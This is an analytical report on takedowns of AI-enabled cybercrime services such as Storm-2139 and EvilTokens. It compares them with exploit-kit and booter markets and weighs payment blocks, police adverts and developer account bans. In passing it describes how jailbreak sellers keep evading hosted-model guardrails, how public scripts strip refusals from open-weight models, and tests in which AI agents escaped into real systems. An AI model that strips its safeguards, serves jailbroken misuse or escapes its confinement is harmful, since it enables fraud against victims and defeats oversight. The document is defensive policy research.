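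Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let it seize a website that the group relied on, and the filings became public in January 2025. On 27 February Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It called them the main developers, but its diagram of the network shows three of the four as providers. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

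The group's members immediately began speculating in their chat channels about who the unidentified defendants were, and some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed others in the group. One email described a service with over 3,500 users and accused its operators of stealing perhaps millions of dollars' worth of access. The sender had reason to exaggerate, because he or she was trying to incriminate other people.

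Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. It is good evidence that members stopped trusting each other, which makes a criminal business harder to run. But a frightened seller may either quit or carry on under a new name, and the messages don't show which was more common. They also contain little information about the users, who could have bought other stolen credentials or switched to an open-weight image model.

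The outcome of the case is unclear. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations up to June 2026, credits the action with cutting off the group's income but mentions no arrest, judgment or sentence. It does include such results for other cases. Nigerian police made arrests linked to RaccoonO365 three months after Microsoft seized its domains, and 15 months after a similar seizure, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group behind Caffeine.

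Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit*, an index of announcements up to mid-October 2026, has no headline about Storm-2139 after February 2025. Almost two years after the suit, Microsoft has not reported that anyone went to prison or paid damages, though the court may have ruled without an announcement.

### What EvilTokens sold

EvilTokens counts as an AI misuse service because it sold attacks run partly with AI, although it did not sell jailbreaks. Customers used it to break into Microsoft email accounts, mainly through device-code phishing, and then to work out how to steal money from the victim or the victim's contacts.

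Criminals used the AI mostly after the break-in. A chatbot could summarise and translate the victim's emails, identify who handled payments, suggest whom to impersonate and draft the messages. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that this reduced days or weeks of work to minutes.

Much of this did not need a powerful model. Cisco Talos, summarising research by the security firm Sekoia, reports that EvilTokens used Meta's open-weight Llama models to judge how much money was at stake and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to translate emails. Translating a business email is an ordinary request, and there is no obvious reason for guardrails to block it. Drafting a message in someone else's name is more suspicious, but EvilTokens may still have had little need for jailbreaks. Closing every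 seller of jailbroken chatbots might therefore not have affected it.

EvilTokens launched in February 2026 and charged $1,500 to join plus $500 a month. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 hijacked inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, and *See No EvilTokens* (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 8,700 compromised accounts in SpyCloud's data. Microsoft's total averages roughly 1,600 inboxes a month. Removing the service could have protected about that many each month at most, unless Microsoft missed many victims or the service was growing quickly.

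EvilTokens probably had fewer committed customers than the reported number of users. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*, reports that about 1,000 criminals used the service and that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, traced about $1.1 million in payments up to June. That averages about $1,100 per customer, which is less than the joining fee. The average may be low because some customers joined after June or shared an account, or because Coinbase missed some payments.

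Cheaper products are another possible explanation. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’* (Roberts, 2026) gives a price of only $100–300 a month. It dates the first payments to October 2025, four months before the launch, so the operators may have been selling something else first. According to Cisco Talos, they sold pages designed to block security scanners as a separate product.

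### Courts, police and suppliers

Microsoft gave the Metropolitan Police information about EvilTokens' administrators in August 2026. On 15 September, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites under an American court order. They disabled another 150 domains, according to Greig, or more than 175, according to Kapko. Police arrested two men in the London area on 18 September and released them on bail. Kapko and Greig both give that date for the arrests, but Roberts gives 11 September.

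| | Storm-2139 | EvilTokens |
|---|---|---|
| Civil court | Website seized, four people named | 50 websites seized, at least 150 other domains disabled |
| Police | Microsoft was preparing referrals in February 2025 | Two men arrested, then bailed |
| Suppliers and other companies | Microsoft, whose own AI service the group abused | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Coinbase and others |

In the Storm-2139 case, the civil suit allowed Microsoft to act before it knew who the defendants were. Health-ISAC, the health organisations' group that had joined the Tycoon suit, was also a plaintiff against EvilTokens. Seizing 50 EvilTokens websites could not have removed every phishing page, because Sekoia had already found more than 1,000 pages connected with the service by April. But the operators used those 50 websites to run the service, so losing them should have done more damage than losing 50 phishing pages.

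The arrests are the main reason to expect a more lasting effect than the Tycoon takedown had. Police say they arrested the two men for money laundering and for making articles for use in fraud, and Microsoft believes they were the main operators of EvilTokens. If that is right, the service lost the people most able to rebuild it. But neither man had been convicted, and Microsoft's court filings, still sealed on 22 September, refer to five other unidentified people who allegedly provided support or used the service.

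Cloudflare could act directly because EvilTokens' customers had hosted about 500 phishing domains on its platform. Microsoft called OpenAI an important partner but gave no details of its role. OpenAI could presumably have closed any accounts EvilTokens was using, but it could not withdraw the Llama models, which another host could run. Coinbase reportedly traced payments rather than blocking them. The payments went through the Tron blockchain, so investigators had no bank to pressure.

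The operation had some benefit even if EvilTokens' customers didn't give up. The companies notified potential victims, who could then end the criminals' access to their accounts. According to Coinbase, EvilTokens' operators were also working on tools to attack Okta and Gmail accounts, so the operation may have delayed attacks on a new group of victims.

### What happened between October and December?

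As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of EvilTokens returning. That is mildly encouraging, since CrowdStrike found Tycoon working again within days. But Kali365 kept running under a new name after its supposed retirement, and a renamed EvilTokens could also be hard to recognise.

If ARToken survived the seizures, EvilTokens' customers had a familiar product to move to, but nobody seems to have reported whether it did. Cisco Talos had identified ARToken by early July as a control panel that shared infrastructure and much of its design with EvilTokens. It let customers manage hijacked accounts, search them for keywords and send emails as the victim. Cisco Talos traced its phishing emails back to 20 April, so it was in use before the September operation. It may have been another version of EvilTokens, a customer's altered copy or a closely related service.

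Kali365 was another alternative. The FBI (2026) warned in May that it offered AI-written phishing emails, and Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* describes it adding the technique that EvilTokens had popularised. It cost half as much a month as EvilTokens and had no reported joining fee, so customers who switched would have saved money. Judging by price alone, the takedown should have deterred very few of them.

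Quality is harder to compare. ThreatRoundup's *Kali365 Never Died* (2026) summarises researcher Newton Paul's analysis of Nova, a newer version of Kali365. Nova writes phishing emails with AI, collects the victim's contacts and sends alerts when chosen words appear in the inbox. ThreatRoundup doesn't describe anything like EvilTokens' ability to plan a fraud. If Nova lacks it, customers who switched may hijack as many inboxes but make less money from them. However, they could paste the emails into an ordinary AI model, which would take longer but might work nearly as well.

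Nova looks more like a planned update to Kali365 than a response to the court order against EvilTokens. It shares 83% of its code with the last version of Kali365 supplied to resellers, and someone had installed that version within 83 minutes of the first copy of Nova. Nova's timing does look like evidence of displacement, because it appeared on 16 September, the day after the court order, and by late November it was the most common phishing panel that Paul saw, with 147 online. But Microsoft did not announce its operation until 22 September, although EvilTokens' customers would probably have noticed problems sooner.

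Paul's count doesn't show how many customers Nova gained, either. Each Nova customer seems to run a separate panel, so Nova could have more panels than a larger service whose customers share one. He also found 387 other panels based on the resellers' version of Kali365, and a drop in those could offset some of Nova's growth. ThreatRoundup does not connect Nova's growth with EvilTokens.

A different phishing kit, Outsider, gives another reason for caution. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the kit continued to generate pages after an operation led by Google. The 700 pages show that Outsider survived, but without a count from before the operation, they don't show whether it shrank.

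The figures for EvilTokens before the takedown are not much better. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) credits the service with the 1,380% increase that Huntress reported, but that figure covers all device-code phishing.

### What data would show an effect?

Microsoft could provide the most useful figures by publishing a weekly count of the fraudulent device-code logins it detects. Device-code phishing goes through Microsoft's real login page whichever kit the criminal uses, so the count would still include a customer who moved from EvilTokens to Nova, just as the decoys' records still included booter customers who switched services.

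Microsoft would have to apply the same detection rules before and after 15 September and adjust for employers who had blocked device-code logins, because those blocks would reduce attacks even if EvilTokens were still running. The count should go back at least to February and continue for several months after the operation. Booter attacks recovered within about three to ten weeks, and by early December almost 12 weeks had passed since the operation, so the main effect on phishing may already have ended.

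Microsoft says its earlier action against Storm-1152, which sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. That figure covers sign-ups through any seller, so it is much closer to a net effect than a count of seized domains is. But Microsoft's summary doesn't give the period, so the reduction may have been brief.

For Storm-2139, the equivalent would be the number of attempts to make forbidden images with stolen credentials. Microsoft could count the attempts on its own service, but it would need records from other AI developers to detect customers who had moved to their services. Nobody would have records for people running open-weight models on their own computers. Reports from victims, or requests to remove fake sexual images, would help measure that misuse.

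Microsoft told Kapko that it could not estimate the total fraud from EvilTokens and had linked only 13 complaints to the service, with losses of about $1.7 million. The true total is almost certainly higher, because customers had paid the operators about $1.1 million by June and few would have kept paying if they were barely covering their costs. But it is surely far below the nearly $1.6 billion you would get by multiplying the average loss per complaint, about $131,000, by 12,000 inboxes, because many break-ins never lead to a payment.

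Thirteen complaints, or about five every three months, are also too few to show a change. If complaints arrive independently, there would be roughly a one-in-eight chance of seeing two or fewer in the next three months even if the takedown had no effect. A better measure would be all losses from hijacked business email, grouped by the date of the theft because victims may take weeks to discover and report it.

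A price rise at Kali365, Nova and similar services soon after 15 September would suggest a shortage, as Neutrino's increase did. Stable prices would suggest that customers could switch easily or that many had lost interest. Attack counts could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to know what customers actually paid, since EvilTokens' advertised prices are hard to reconcile with its income.

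Coinbase may already have the best means of following individual customers, because its researchers found more than 700 addresses that had paid EvilTokens. If they checked which of those addresses paid another criminal service after September, they could estimate how many customers switched and how soon. The estimate would be a minimum, since some criminals would create new addresses. Nobody has published such an estimate for EvilTokens.

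## Where does the exploit-kit comparison hold for AI, and where does it fail?

Nobody has measured how AI misuse changes when a leading seller disappears, so any prediction depends on how closely jailbreak services resemble exploit kits. The comparison holds best for jailbreaks of hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. These jailbreaks soon stop working, so customers need a seller who keeps finding new ones. The comparison fails for open-weight models, which keep working after the seller disappears, and for requests that look harmless enough to get past guardrails without a jailbreak.

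| Test | Exploit kits | AI misuse services | Does this favour removing an AI seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the product decay without upkeep? | Customers left within weeks, although exploits could work for a year or two | Public jailbreaks fail within days; downloaded models never expire | Yes for jailbreaks, no for downloaded models |
| What must a new seller invest? | An exploit budget that could exceed $100,000 | Often a few dollars and some free software | No |
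| How easily can others copy it? | Leaked code was easy to copy but soon out of date | Prompts and models are both easy to copy | Mostly no |
| Who can close the hole for everyone? | Browser and plug-in makers, once users updated | The developer of a hosted model, at once; nobody for open-weight models | Yes for hosted models only |
| What can buyers use instead? | Rival kits or malicious email | Rival sellers, free jailbreaks, open-weight models or ordinary accounts | No |
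| How concentrated are sales? | One kit sometimes had over half the market | No known leader | No |

### How fast the product decays

Use of Blackhole fell by 98% within six weeks of its author's arrest. Jailbreaks go out of date faster than exploits did. Hughes and colleagues found that the methods shared by forum users usually stopped working within about a week, so a service that lost the person who finds its jailbreaks should collapse at least as fast as Blackhole. But they could study only methods that people discussed openly, and the developer may take longer to notice a jailbreak that one seller keeps secret.

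Products that rely on hosted models can also stop working when developers retire old versions. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe MalTerminal, malware that asked an OpenAI model to write malicious code. Researchers discovered it in September 2025, but it used an interface that OpenAI had deprecated almost two years earlier. Developers can also cancel the access key that such malware uses, which Ciancaglini and Sancho call a kill switch. Researchers at New York University built a prototype that avoided this problem by downloading a model to the victim's computer, but a download of more than ten gigabytes is likely to attract attention.

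Hughes and colleagues describe offline models as "frozen in time". A jailbreak that works on a downloaded model today will still work next year, because nobody can change that copy. Old copies of Blackhole became useless as people updated the software it attacked. An altered model's knowledge of software flaws will go out of date in the same way, but a model that can write convincing phishing emails will still be able to after its seller goes to prison.

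### Entry costs and copying

Exploit-kit authors copied each other too. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* found that most exploits introduced in one kit reappeared in others. But software makers had more time to fix the flaws behind copied exploits, so a leading kit still needed new exploits.

A jailbreak is usually just text, so anyone who learns it can repost it for free. Trim, who built an attack tool around Claude, had already given away six jailbreak methods on a forum, according to Mascellino. But sellers can keep their best prompts on their own servers, as Blackhole's author did with his code. The developer is also more likely to notice a jailbreak that many people use, so copying tends to shorten the time it works, and a rival who copies one will soon need another.

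Copying a model doesn't have that drawback. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies 11,598 open-weight models without effective guardrails on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of these, 548 were made with a technique that removes refusals without retraining the model. The descriptions of 180 of those 548 name the script used, and only six different scripts appear, all of them public. In tests, models altered with this technique answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for the originals. A new seller therefore doesn't need to know how to remove guardrails, because other people have already done it.

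Sellers have less choice than the total of 11,598 models implies, because about three-quarters were compressed versions of others on the list, although compression does help customers with cheaper computers. Download counts also overstate criminal use. The most popular model, with over 19 million downloads, was a general-purpose Mistral model that came without guardrails, and most of its users presumably wanted it for lawful reasons.

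### Fixing a model and fixing a browser

The biggest difference between the two markets is how quickly a fix reaches everyone. Exploit kits could keep infecting people who had not updated their browsers. Shortly after the Blackhole arrest, Cisco Talos advised readers to turn off Java in their browsers, which protected only those who followed the advice. The developer of a hosted model can change it for all users at once, including criminals who would rather keep the old version.

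Suppose a browser maker and a model developer each take ten days to fix a new weakness, and every 30 days half of the users who still need the browser update install it. The jailbreak stops working for everyone after ten days, but the exploit still works on half of its original targets after 40 days, a quarter after 70 and an eighth after 100. Over its whole life, the exploit is worth as much to criminals as one that worked on every target for about 53 days. A jailbreak seller would therefore need about five new weaknesses for each one that an exploit-kit author needed.

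Finding five times as many weaknesses is a serious burden if each takes an expert several weeks, but not if each takes an afternoon. Losing a skilled jailbreaker should therefore matter most to customers who want to use the best-protected models.

Model developers can also see the requests people send them, including those that a seller of jailbroken access passes on for customers. They can search their records for similar requests, close the accounts and give evidence to the police. Exploit-kit authors never had to send their customers' attacks through a company that wanted to stop them, and a browser maker usually learned about an attack only after someone investigated it. Hughes and colleagues note that police could also monitor what users do on chatbots.

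Blocking a jailbreak does less for victims than fixing a browser. An updated browser was safe from every kit that relied on the old flaw. When a developer blocks a jailbreak, victims' computers are as vulnerable as before, and the criminal can attack them with another model or with ordinary attack software.

Developers also cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, but Lin and colleagues found that it acted only when users reported one. By then the model may be available elsewhere, because a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread to five other sites. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after 5 to 13 months, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети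 под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). If that is right, even perfect guardrails on hosted models would keep a new ability from criminals for about a year at most.

Developers also can't easily block requests that look innocent. Hughes and colleagues found that AI was most useful to forum users who broke a programming job into ordinary steps, which doesn't require a jailbreak. One user asked ChatGPT for a program to download emails from a server and list their subject lines. Both an office worker and a thief who has broken into someone's inbox might want that program.

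A developer might recognise a crime from a long series of such requests, but criminals can divide the work. Trim's platform split its work between two models, so Anthropic could have seen only part of each job. Stolen accounts also make detection harder, because the requests appear to come from a genuine customer.

### What buyers can switch to, and who leads the market

Customers who lose an AI seller may not need another criminal supplier, whereas Blackhole's customers had to find another kit or change their methods. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that free tools and stolen access to legitimate services often remain the default at the cheap end of the market. When forum users asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, others generally told them to use the AI agents that legitimate companies already offered, according to Hughes and colleagues. Customers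 can also use ready-made attack scripts, which sellers often give away once the scripts become less effective.

The AI market also has no obvious leader to remove. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) cites an estimate that Blackhole was behind more than half of web threats in 2012, but no AI seller is known to have a comparable share. In June 2026 Rapid7 described a volatile market with no dominant model, in which many brand names were disposable. That seems to conflict with the consolidation Ciancaglini and Sancho had seen six months earlier. Both descriptions could be accurate if a few famous names survive while the services behind them keep changing, as happened with WormGPT.

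The models behind these services may be a better target, since many sellers have relied on the same few. But a newer sample suggests that sellers can easily change models. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running uncensored models, and 79% used more than one model. The most popular uncensored model appeared on 18 sites. Most of the sites offered erotic role-play and only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, so sellers of attack tools may be less flexible.

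### Predictions for each kind of service

Removing a leading seller could reduce misuse for a year or more, delay it by a few weeks or months, or only send customers to various other sellers and tools. The predictions below assume that police remove the seller but developers don't strengthen their guardrails at the same time.

| Service | Most likely effect of removing the leader | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
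| Jailbreak wrapper | A delay of days or weeks, then scattering | Moderate |
| Hosted "uncensored" model | Scattering, with almost no delay | High |
| Stolen accounts | A short delay at most | Moderate |
| Attack tool | A delay of weeks or months, with some chance of a lasting reduction | Low |

A jailbreak wrapper would probably stop working soon without its maintainer, but most customers could find another wrapper within days. The delay would be longer if few people knew how to jailbreak the model the customers wanted. Customers might then accept a weaker model, which would reduce the harm somewhat even if they sent as many requests.

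If a website selling access to an "uncensored" model is shut down, its customers will most likely scatter. Some will run a model themselves, and the rest will find another website, because a rival can download the same model or a similar one and start selling access to it.

Dealers in stolen accounts are also easy to replace. 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* reports that Google's chief threat analyst told the *Financial Times* that some dealers promise customers a free replacement if the developer closes an account. A dealer who can do this must have a steady supply of stolen credentials, and the thieves who provide them could sell to other dealers.

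Removing the whole supply chain might reduce crime more than removing only the seller. Techzine describes an operation in which three linked groups found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Researchers' decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or about 972 a day. Arresting only the group that sold the access would leave the other two free to find another seller.

If customers switch dealers, the owners of the stolen accounts keep losing money. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that this kind of theft has left victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

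A lasting reduction seems reasonably possible only for attack tools, because they combine several steps that unskilled customers can't easily put together themselves. But the worked example of a monopolist and its successors showed that the successors may have to be much worse than the monopolist before total sales fall below their old level. No independent test has compared the leading AI attack tools with their rivals, so confidence in this prediction has to be low.

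### Are sellers too easy to replace?

The argument against targeting sellers is that they add very little of their own. Kommersant reports on leaked code from one service that advertised an AI for hackers. The service ran an open-weight Mistral model with instructions to pretend that it had no restrictions, and its answers summarised public articles about cybersecurity. The advertised tools for scanning networks and generating viruses did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Closing the service would have done little to protect anyone except customers who might have wasted their money on it.

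Skilled customers may not need sellers even for complicated attacks. CyberInsider reports that, according to Google, one criminal with a group of AI agents took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details. If many criminals can do that, any attack tool will soon be easy to replace.

One fast operation doesn't prove that many criminals can do the same, and beginners on the forums were still struggling with AI coding tools in 2026. The argument is therefore stronger for skilled criminals, who could replace a seller themselves and probably do most of the damage, than for beginners, who would have to find another seller.

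A seller who is back online within hours may still lose most of their customers. This happened to the booters seized in 2022, although booter attacks as a whole soon recovered. A seller of AI misuse could lose customers in the same way. A takedown could therefore cause a useful delay even when sellers are easy to replace, but a lasting reduction is unlikely.

### Could an attack service become the next Blackhole?

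The best argument for targeting sellers is that the most expensive services offer much more than access to a model. Rapid7 says professional systems can cost thousands of dollars. Customers pay for a reliable operator and for connections to other criminal tools, such as phishing kits, password-stealing malware and support for ransomware. A rival can copy a prompt in seconds but needs time to build a reputation and find dependable partners. Blackhole's author had similar advantages in his encryption service and the person who bought exploits for him.

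This kind of service may become more important as AI agents improve. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in November that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Hughes and colleagues use the name "Stand-Alone Complex" for a possible future in which a criminal can rent a service that does roughly the work of a whole gang. A customer who relied on one seller for every stage of an attack would find that seller very hard to replace.

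In data from public forums up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware or tools for sale that included a language model, and no market for AI services to run booters or botnets. Trim advertised his platform a few months later, so that finding is already somewhat out of date. Sellers who charge thousands of dollars may also avoid public forums.

Fully automated attacks still appear uncommon. Positive Technologies and ITMO examined 55 documented cases involving AI and found autonomous or nearly autonomous activity in only five, according to Kommersant. Those five included lawful searches for software flaws and tests in which AI agents escaped into real systems, so fewer than five were criminal. But published cases are not a random sample, and investigators can't always tell how much of an attack a human directed.

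AI may also make attack services easier to replace by reducing the work needed to build a competitor. The criminal who launched an operation in under six hours presumably had to write less code than Blackhole's author did. A new service would still need time to build a reputation and find partners, so a leading service's position may come to depend more on these than on its software.

As of December 2026, the evidence suggests that most AI sellers are easy to replace. Integrated attack services may be an exception, but nobody has shown that one has become as hard to replace as Blackhole was. Blackhole's rivals found it difficult to replace, but its customers still found other kits within weeks.

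### What evidence would decide between these views?

The most direct evidence of how hard a service is to replace would be how long rivals take to match it after police remove it. Researchers could list what the service did for customers, then test competing services every month, with legal permission. If a rival could do the same things within a few weeks, the service was easy to replace. It was much harder to replace than a jailbreak wrapper if, after six months, no rival could match it and attacks by its former customers remained well below their previous level.

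Data from seized servers would help explain the result. Positive Technologies and ITMO examined leaked code and found fake features that no seller would have disclosed in an advert. Without releasing the code, police could publish how much of a seized service's software was original, which models it used and how many customers paid more than once. A service with a lot of original software and many repeat customers would be a better target than a well-known one that relies on someone else's model.

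The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Developers may have been closing accounts faster than thieves could replace them, but Google also reported growing demand, which would raise prices even if supply had not changed. According to 龙, stolen access was still available at discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. A price rise just after a takedown, like the rise in Neutrino's price, would be better evidence of a shortage.

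It would also help to follow skilled and unskilled customers separately, because a takedown that stops only beginners might barely reduce victims' losses. If experienced criminals also stopped for several months, the seller must have been providing something they could not easily build or buy elsewhere.

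## What can be done besides removing the leading seller?

Most sellers of AI misuse services are easy to replace, so it may be better to target something they all need. Police and companies can block sellers' payments, discourage customers, persuade upstream suppliers to cut off access, or repeat takedowns so often that sellers never fully recover. Payment blocks have worked well against booters and counterfeiters, but measures by model developers are better suited to AI misuse.

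### Blocking payments

In 2014 most booters relied on PayPal. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, monitored 23 of them for about six weeks and then began reporting their accounts to PayPal, which froze the money in them and looked for other booter accounts. The average account's lifespan fell from about eight days to about three. PayPal payments were unavailable 20% of the time before the action and 63% during it. Seven of the 23 booters closed, and some operators blamed the frozen money. There was no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway.

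PayPal acted against every booter it could identify, so customers couldn't avoid the disruption just by switching sellers. That is a big advantage over seizing one booter's website.

A leaked database shows that income at vDOS, a large booter, fell after PayPal acted. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports that researchers at New York University found monthly revenue of over $42,000 just before PayPal acted and just over $20,000 about a year later. Attacks fell by 40%. In August 2015, PayPal income was $12,458 below its recent average, while Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, replacing about half of the loss. Most customers who had relied on PayPal never came back, and Pandey, Brunt and McCoy also found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that these customers were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. They may have switched to another booter, however, so the 40% drop in attacks is not a net effect.

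Bank card payments gave investigators a similar way to act against sellers of counterfeit drugs and software. A brand owner would buy something from a seller, find out which bank had taken the payment and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues made their own purchases from these sellers over two years. The table, calculated from their counts, shows what happened after a seller stopped using a particular bank account.

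| Next purchase from the seller | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints made drug sellers change banks but apparently didn't make them more likely to stop selling. Changing banks was expensive because banks withheld part of a risky seller's income to cover refunds, and a seller who switched could lose more than $1 million. The software campaign worked better, probably because one manufacturer targeted every seller and every new account. Two sellers kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain.

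Drug sellers also tried to keep out investigators by asking new customers for photo identification. One of their advertisers said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Other criminals saw a business opportunity and set up "bullet-proof" card processors that specialised in serving counterfeiters (McCoy, 2016).

Cryptocurrency weakens payment blocks because no company can close a Bitcoin wallet. But having to pay in cryptocurrency used to put off many customers. Fewer than 2% of registered users paid at Lizard Stresser, a booter that took only Bitcoin, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that took PayPal. Publicity may explain some of the gap, because it led curious people to register. A decade later, AI sellers such as MessiahGPT already charge in cryptocurrency, so their customers must be able to use it, and a payment block would deter far fewer of them.

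Cryptocurrency exchanges, which swap digital money for ordinary money, can make it harder for sellers to cash out. Payments on most blockchains are public, so an exchange can trace money from a known seller's wallet and freeze it if it arrives in a customer's account. If the exchange has checked that customer's identity, it can also tell the police who the customer is. Sellers can avoid this by moving money through several wallets or using an exchange that doesn't check identities, but both add cost and risk.

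Payment blocks need constant work, because booters hid their links to PayPal and opened new accounts within days. The blocks can also hurt lawful businesses. Some companies openly sell unrestricted AI to security researchers and others, and a payment company that wants to avoid trouble may refuse to serve any of them.

### Discouraging customers

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal and linked to a page that suggested lawful alternatives. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on UK targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, and that the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

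Attacks were growing in both countries in 2017, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the advertising campaign, the US slope rose to 6.8 while the UK slope fell to about −0.1. News of a sentencing in the vDOS case came at about the same time as the first adverts, but it seems to have reduced attacks on the UK for only about three weeks.

Such a large effect would be surprising from such a small campaign. In January 2018 the adverts appeared about 12,700 times and got 517 clicks. They may have deterred people who read the warning without clicking, or something else may have held back attacks on the UK.

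A larger test was less encouraging. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied seven police ad campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in attacks on those countries with the change in six similar countries without campaigns. The results were mixed, and they concluded that the adverts were "not clearly effective" in the short term.

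National adverts can't reach attackers who live abroad. In one booter's records, only 48% of the attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country, so even a campaign that stopped every customer there would have left about half the attacks. Google also ended the Norwegian campaign early because it supposedly broke the company's advertising rules. The British result may be real, but police shouldn't count on repeating it.

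The National Crime Agency later set up decoy booters. People who registered on them got a warning instead of an attack service, and the agency kept their details so that police could contact those in the UK. Several thousand people had visited the sites by March 2023, when the agency revealed them. It wanted customers to suspect that any booter might belong to the police.

Vu and colleagues found that forum users felt less safe as the police actions continued, and that some operators left the market. However, the decoys ran alongside the two waves of booter seizures, so nobody can tell how much the decoys contributed to either change.

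A decoy AI service would be easy to build, because many real ones are little more than a website that passes requests to someone else's model. Deciding what to do with the people who registered would be harder. Ordering a denial-of-service attack is a crime in Britain, but wanting a model without guardrails isn't, and some visitors would be researchers or just curious. People who buy AI services for misuse also already have plenty of reason to distrust sellers, since so many are frauds. More distrust might only push them towards open-weight models.

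Adverts might work better on beginners. Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers to hacking value the friends and sense of identity they get from it as much as the knowledge, so adverts could point them to a lawful hacking club that offers some of what they want. But beginners probably cause little of the harm from AI.

These tactics also have drawbacks for the public. Vu and colleagues warn that police-run services raise questions about entrapment and may cause harm. The University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure at keeping young users from getting involved* raises the issue of what accountability the police would need if they used targeted adverts more widely. A person who searches for "AI jailbreak" has done nothing wrong and may not want the police to influence what they see next.

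### What model developers can do

AI developers can act against misuse that involves no criminal seller. Hughes and colleagues describe how, in early 2026, people used the image generator in xAI's Grok to make sexualised and violent pictures of real people without their consent. These users didn't need a jailbreak service, so police could not have prevented the misuse by arresting the people who run them.

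The simplest measure is to ban accounts. OpenAI's 2026 reports describe several rounds of bans, mostly against propaganda campaigns, whose operators can return much as customers of a misuse service can. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers two groups of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI had banned by June. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes a Russian group that promoted a supposed think tank based in Israel. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added a Russian and an Iranian operation.

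These bans took away a useful tool but left much of each operation in place. The think tank's website, which was full of copied and misattributed academic work, could stay online without ChatGPT. OpenAI also judged that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences, so the ban can't have prevented much harm.

*OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Russian users had hidden their location with VPNs, which route a person's traffic through another country. Blocking Russian internet addresses would therefore not have kept them out, and a VPN can also help a banned user open a new account.

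TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and also blocked new registrations. The operation had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation. Blocking registrations makes it harder for the scammers to return, but they can still buy someone else's account. No developer appears to have published how many banned users come back or how long they take, which would be a much better measure of success than the number of bans.

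Even if everyone returns, quicker bans make misuse more expensive. If a stolen account costs $35 and normally lasts 35 days, the criminal pays $1 a day. If the developer closes it after five days, the cost rises to $7 a day, plus the trouble of finding another account. That might be too much for someone who runs small scams. PayPal similarly cut the life of booters' accounts by more than half.

Identity checks can make replacement accounts harder to get. A developer could ask for an official document before giving someone access to the models or features most useful for hacking. This would do little about stolen accounts, because the real owner has already passed the check. It would also exclude some lawful users who have no suitable documents or don't want to hand them over, and the developer would have to protect a large amount of personal data.

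Access keys are a separate weakness. A key is a string of characters that a program sends to show which customer should pay, so anyone who copies it can use the model at that customer's expense. Developers can make keys expire sooner, set spending limits, accept a key only from the customer's network, and search public code for keys that people posted by mistake. These measures make a stolen key less valuable, but they also create work for honest customers, whose software may stop when a key expires or reaches its limit.

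A fix to the model reaches all users at once, whereas the browser updates that weakened exploit kits did so gradually. But stricter guardrails also affect legitimate users. A security researcher and a criminal may ask exactly the same question about a flaw, and a model that refuses the criminal will also refuse the researcher.

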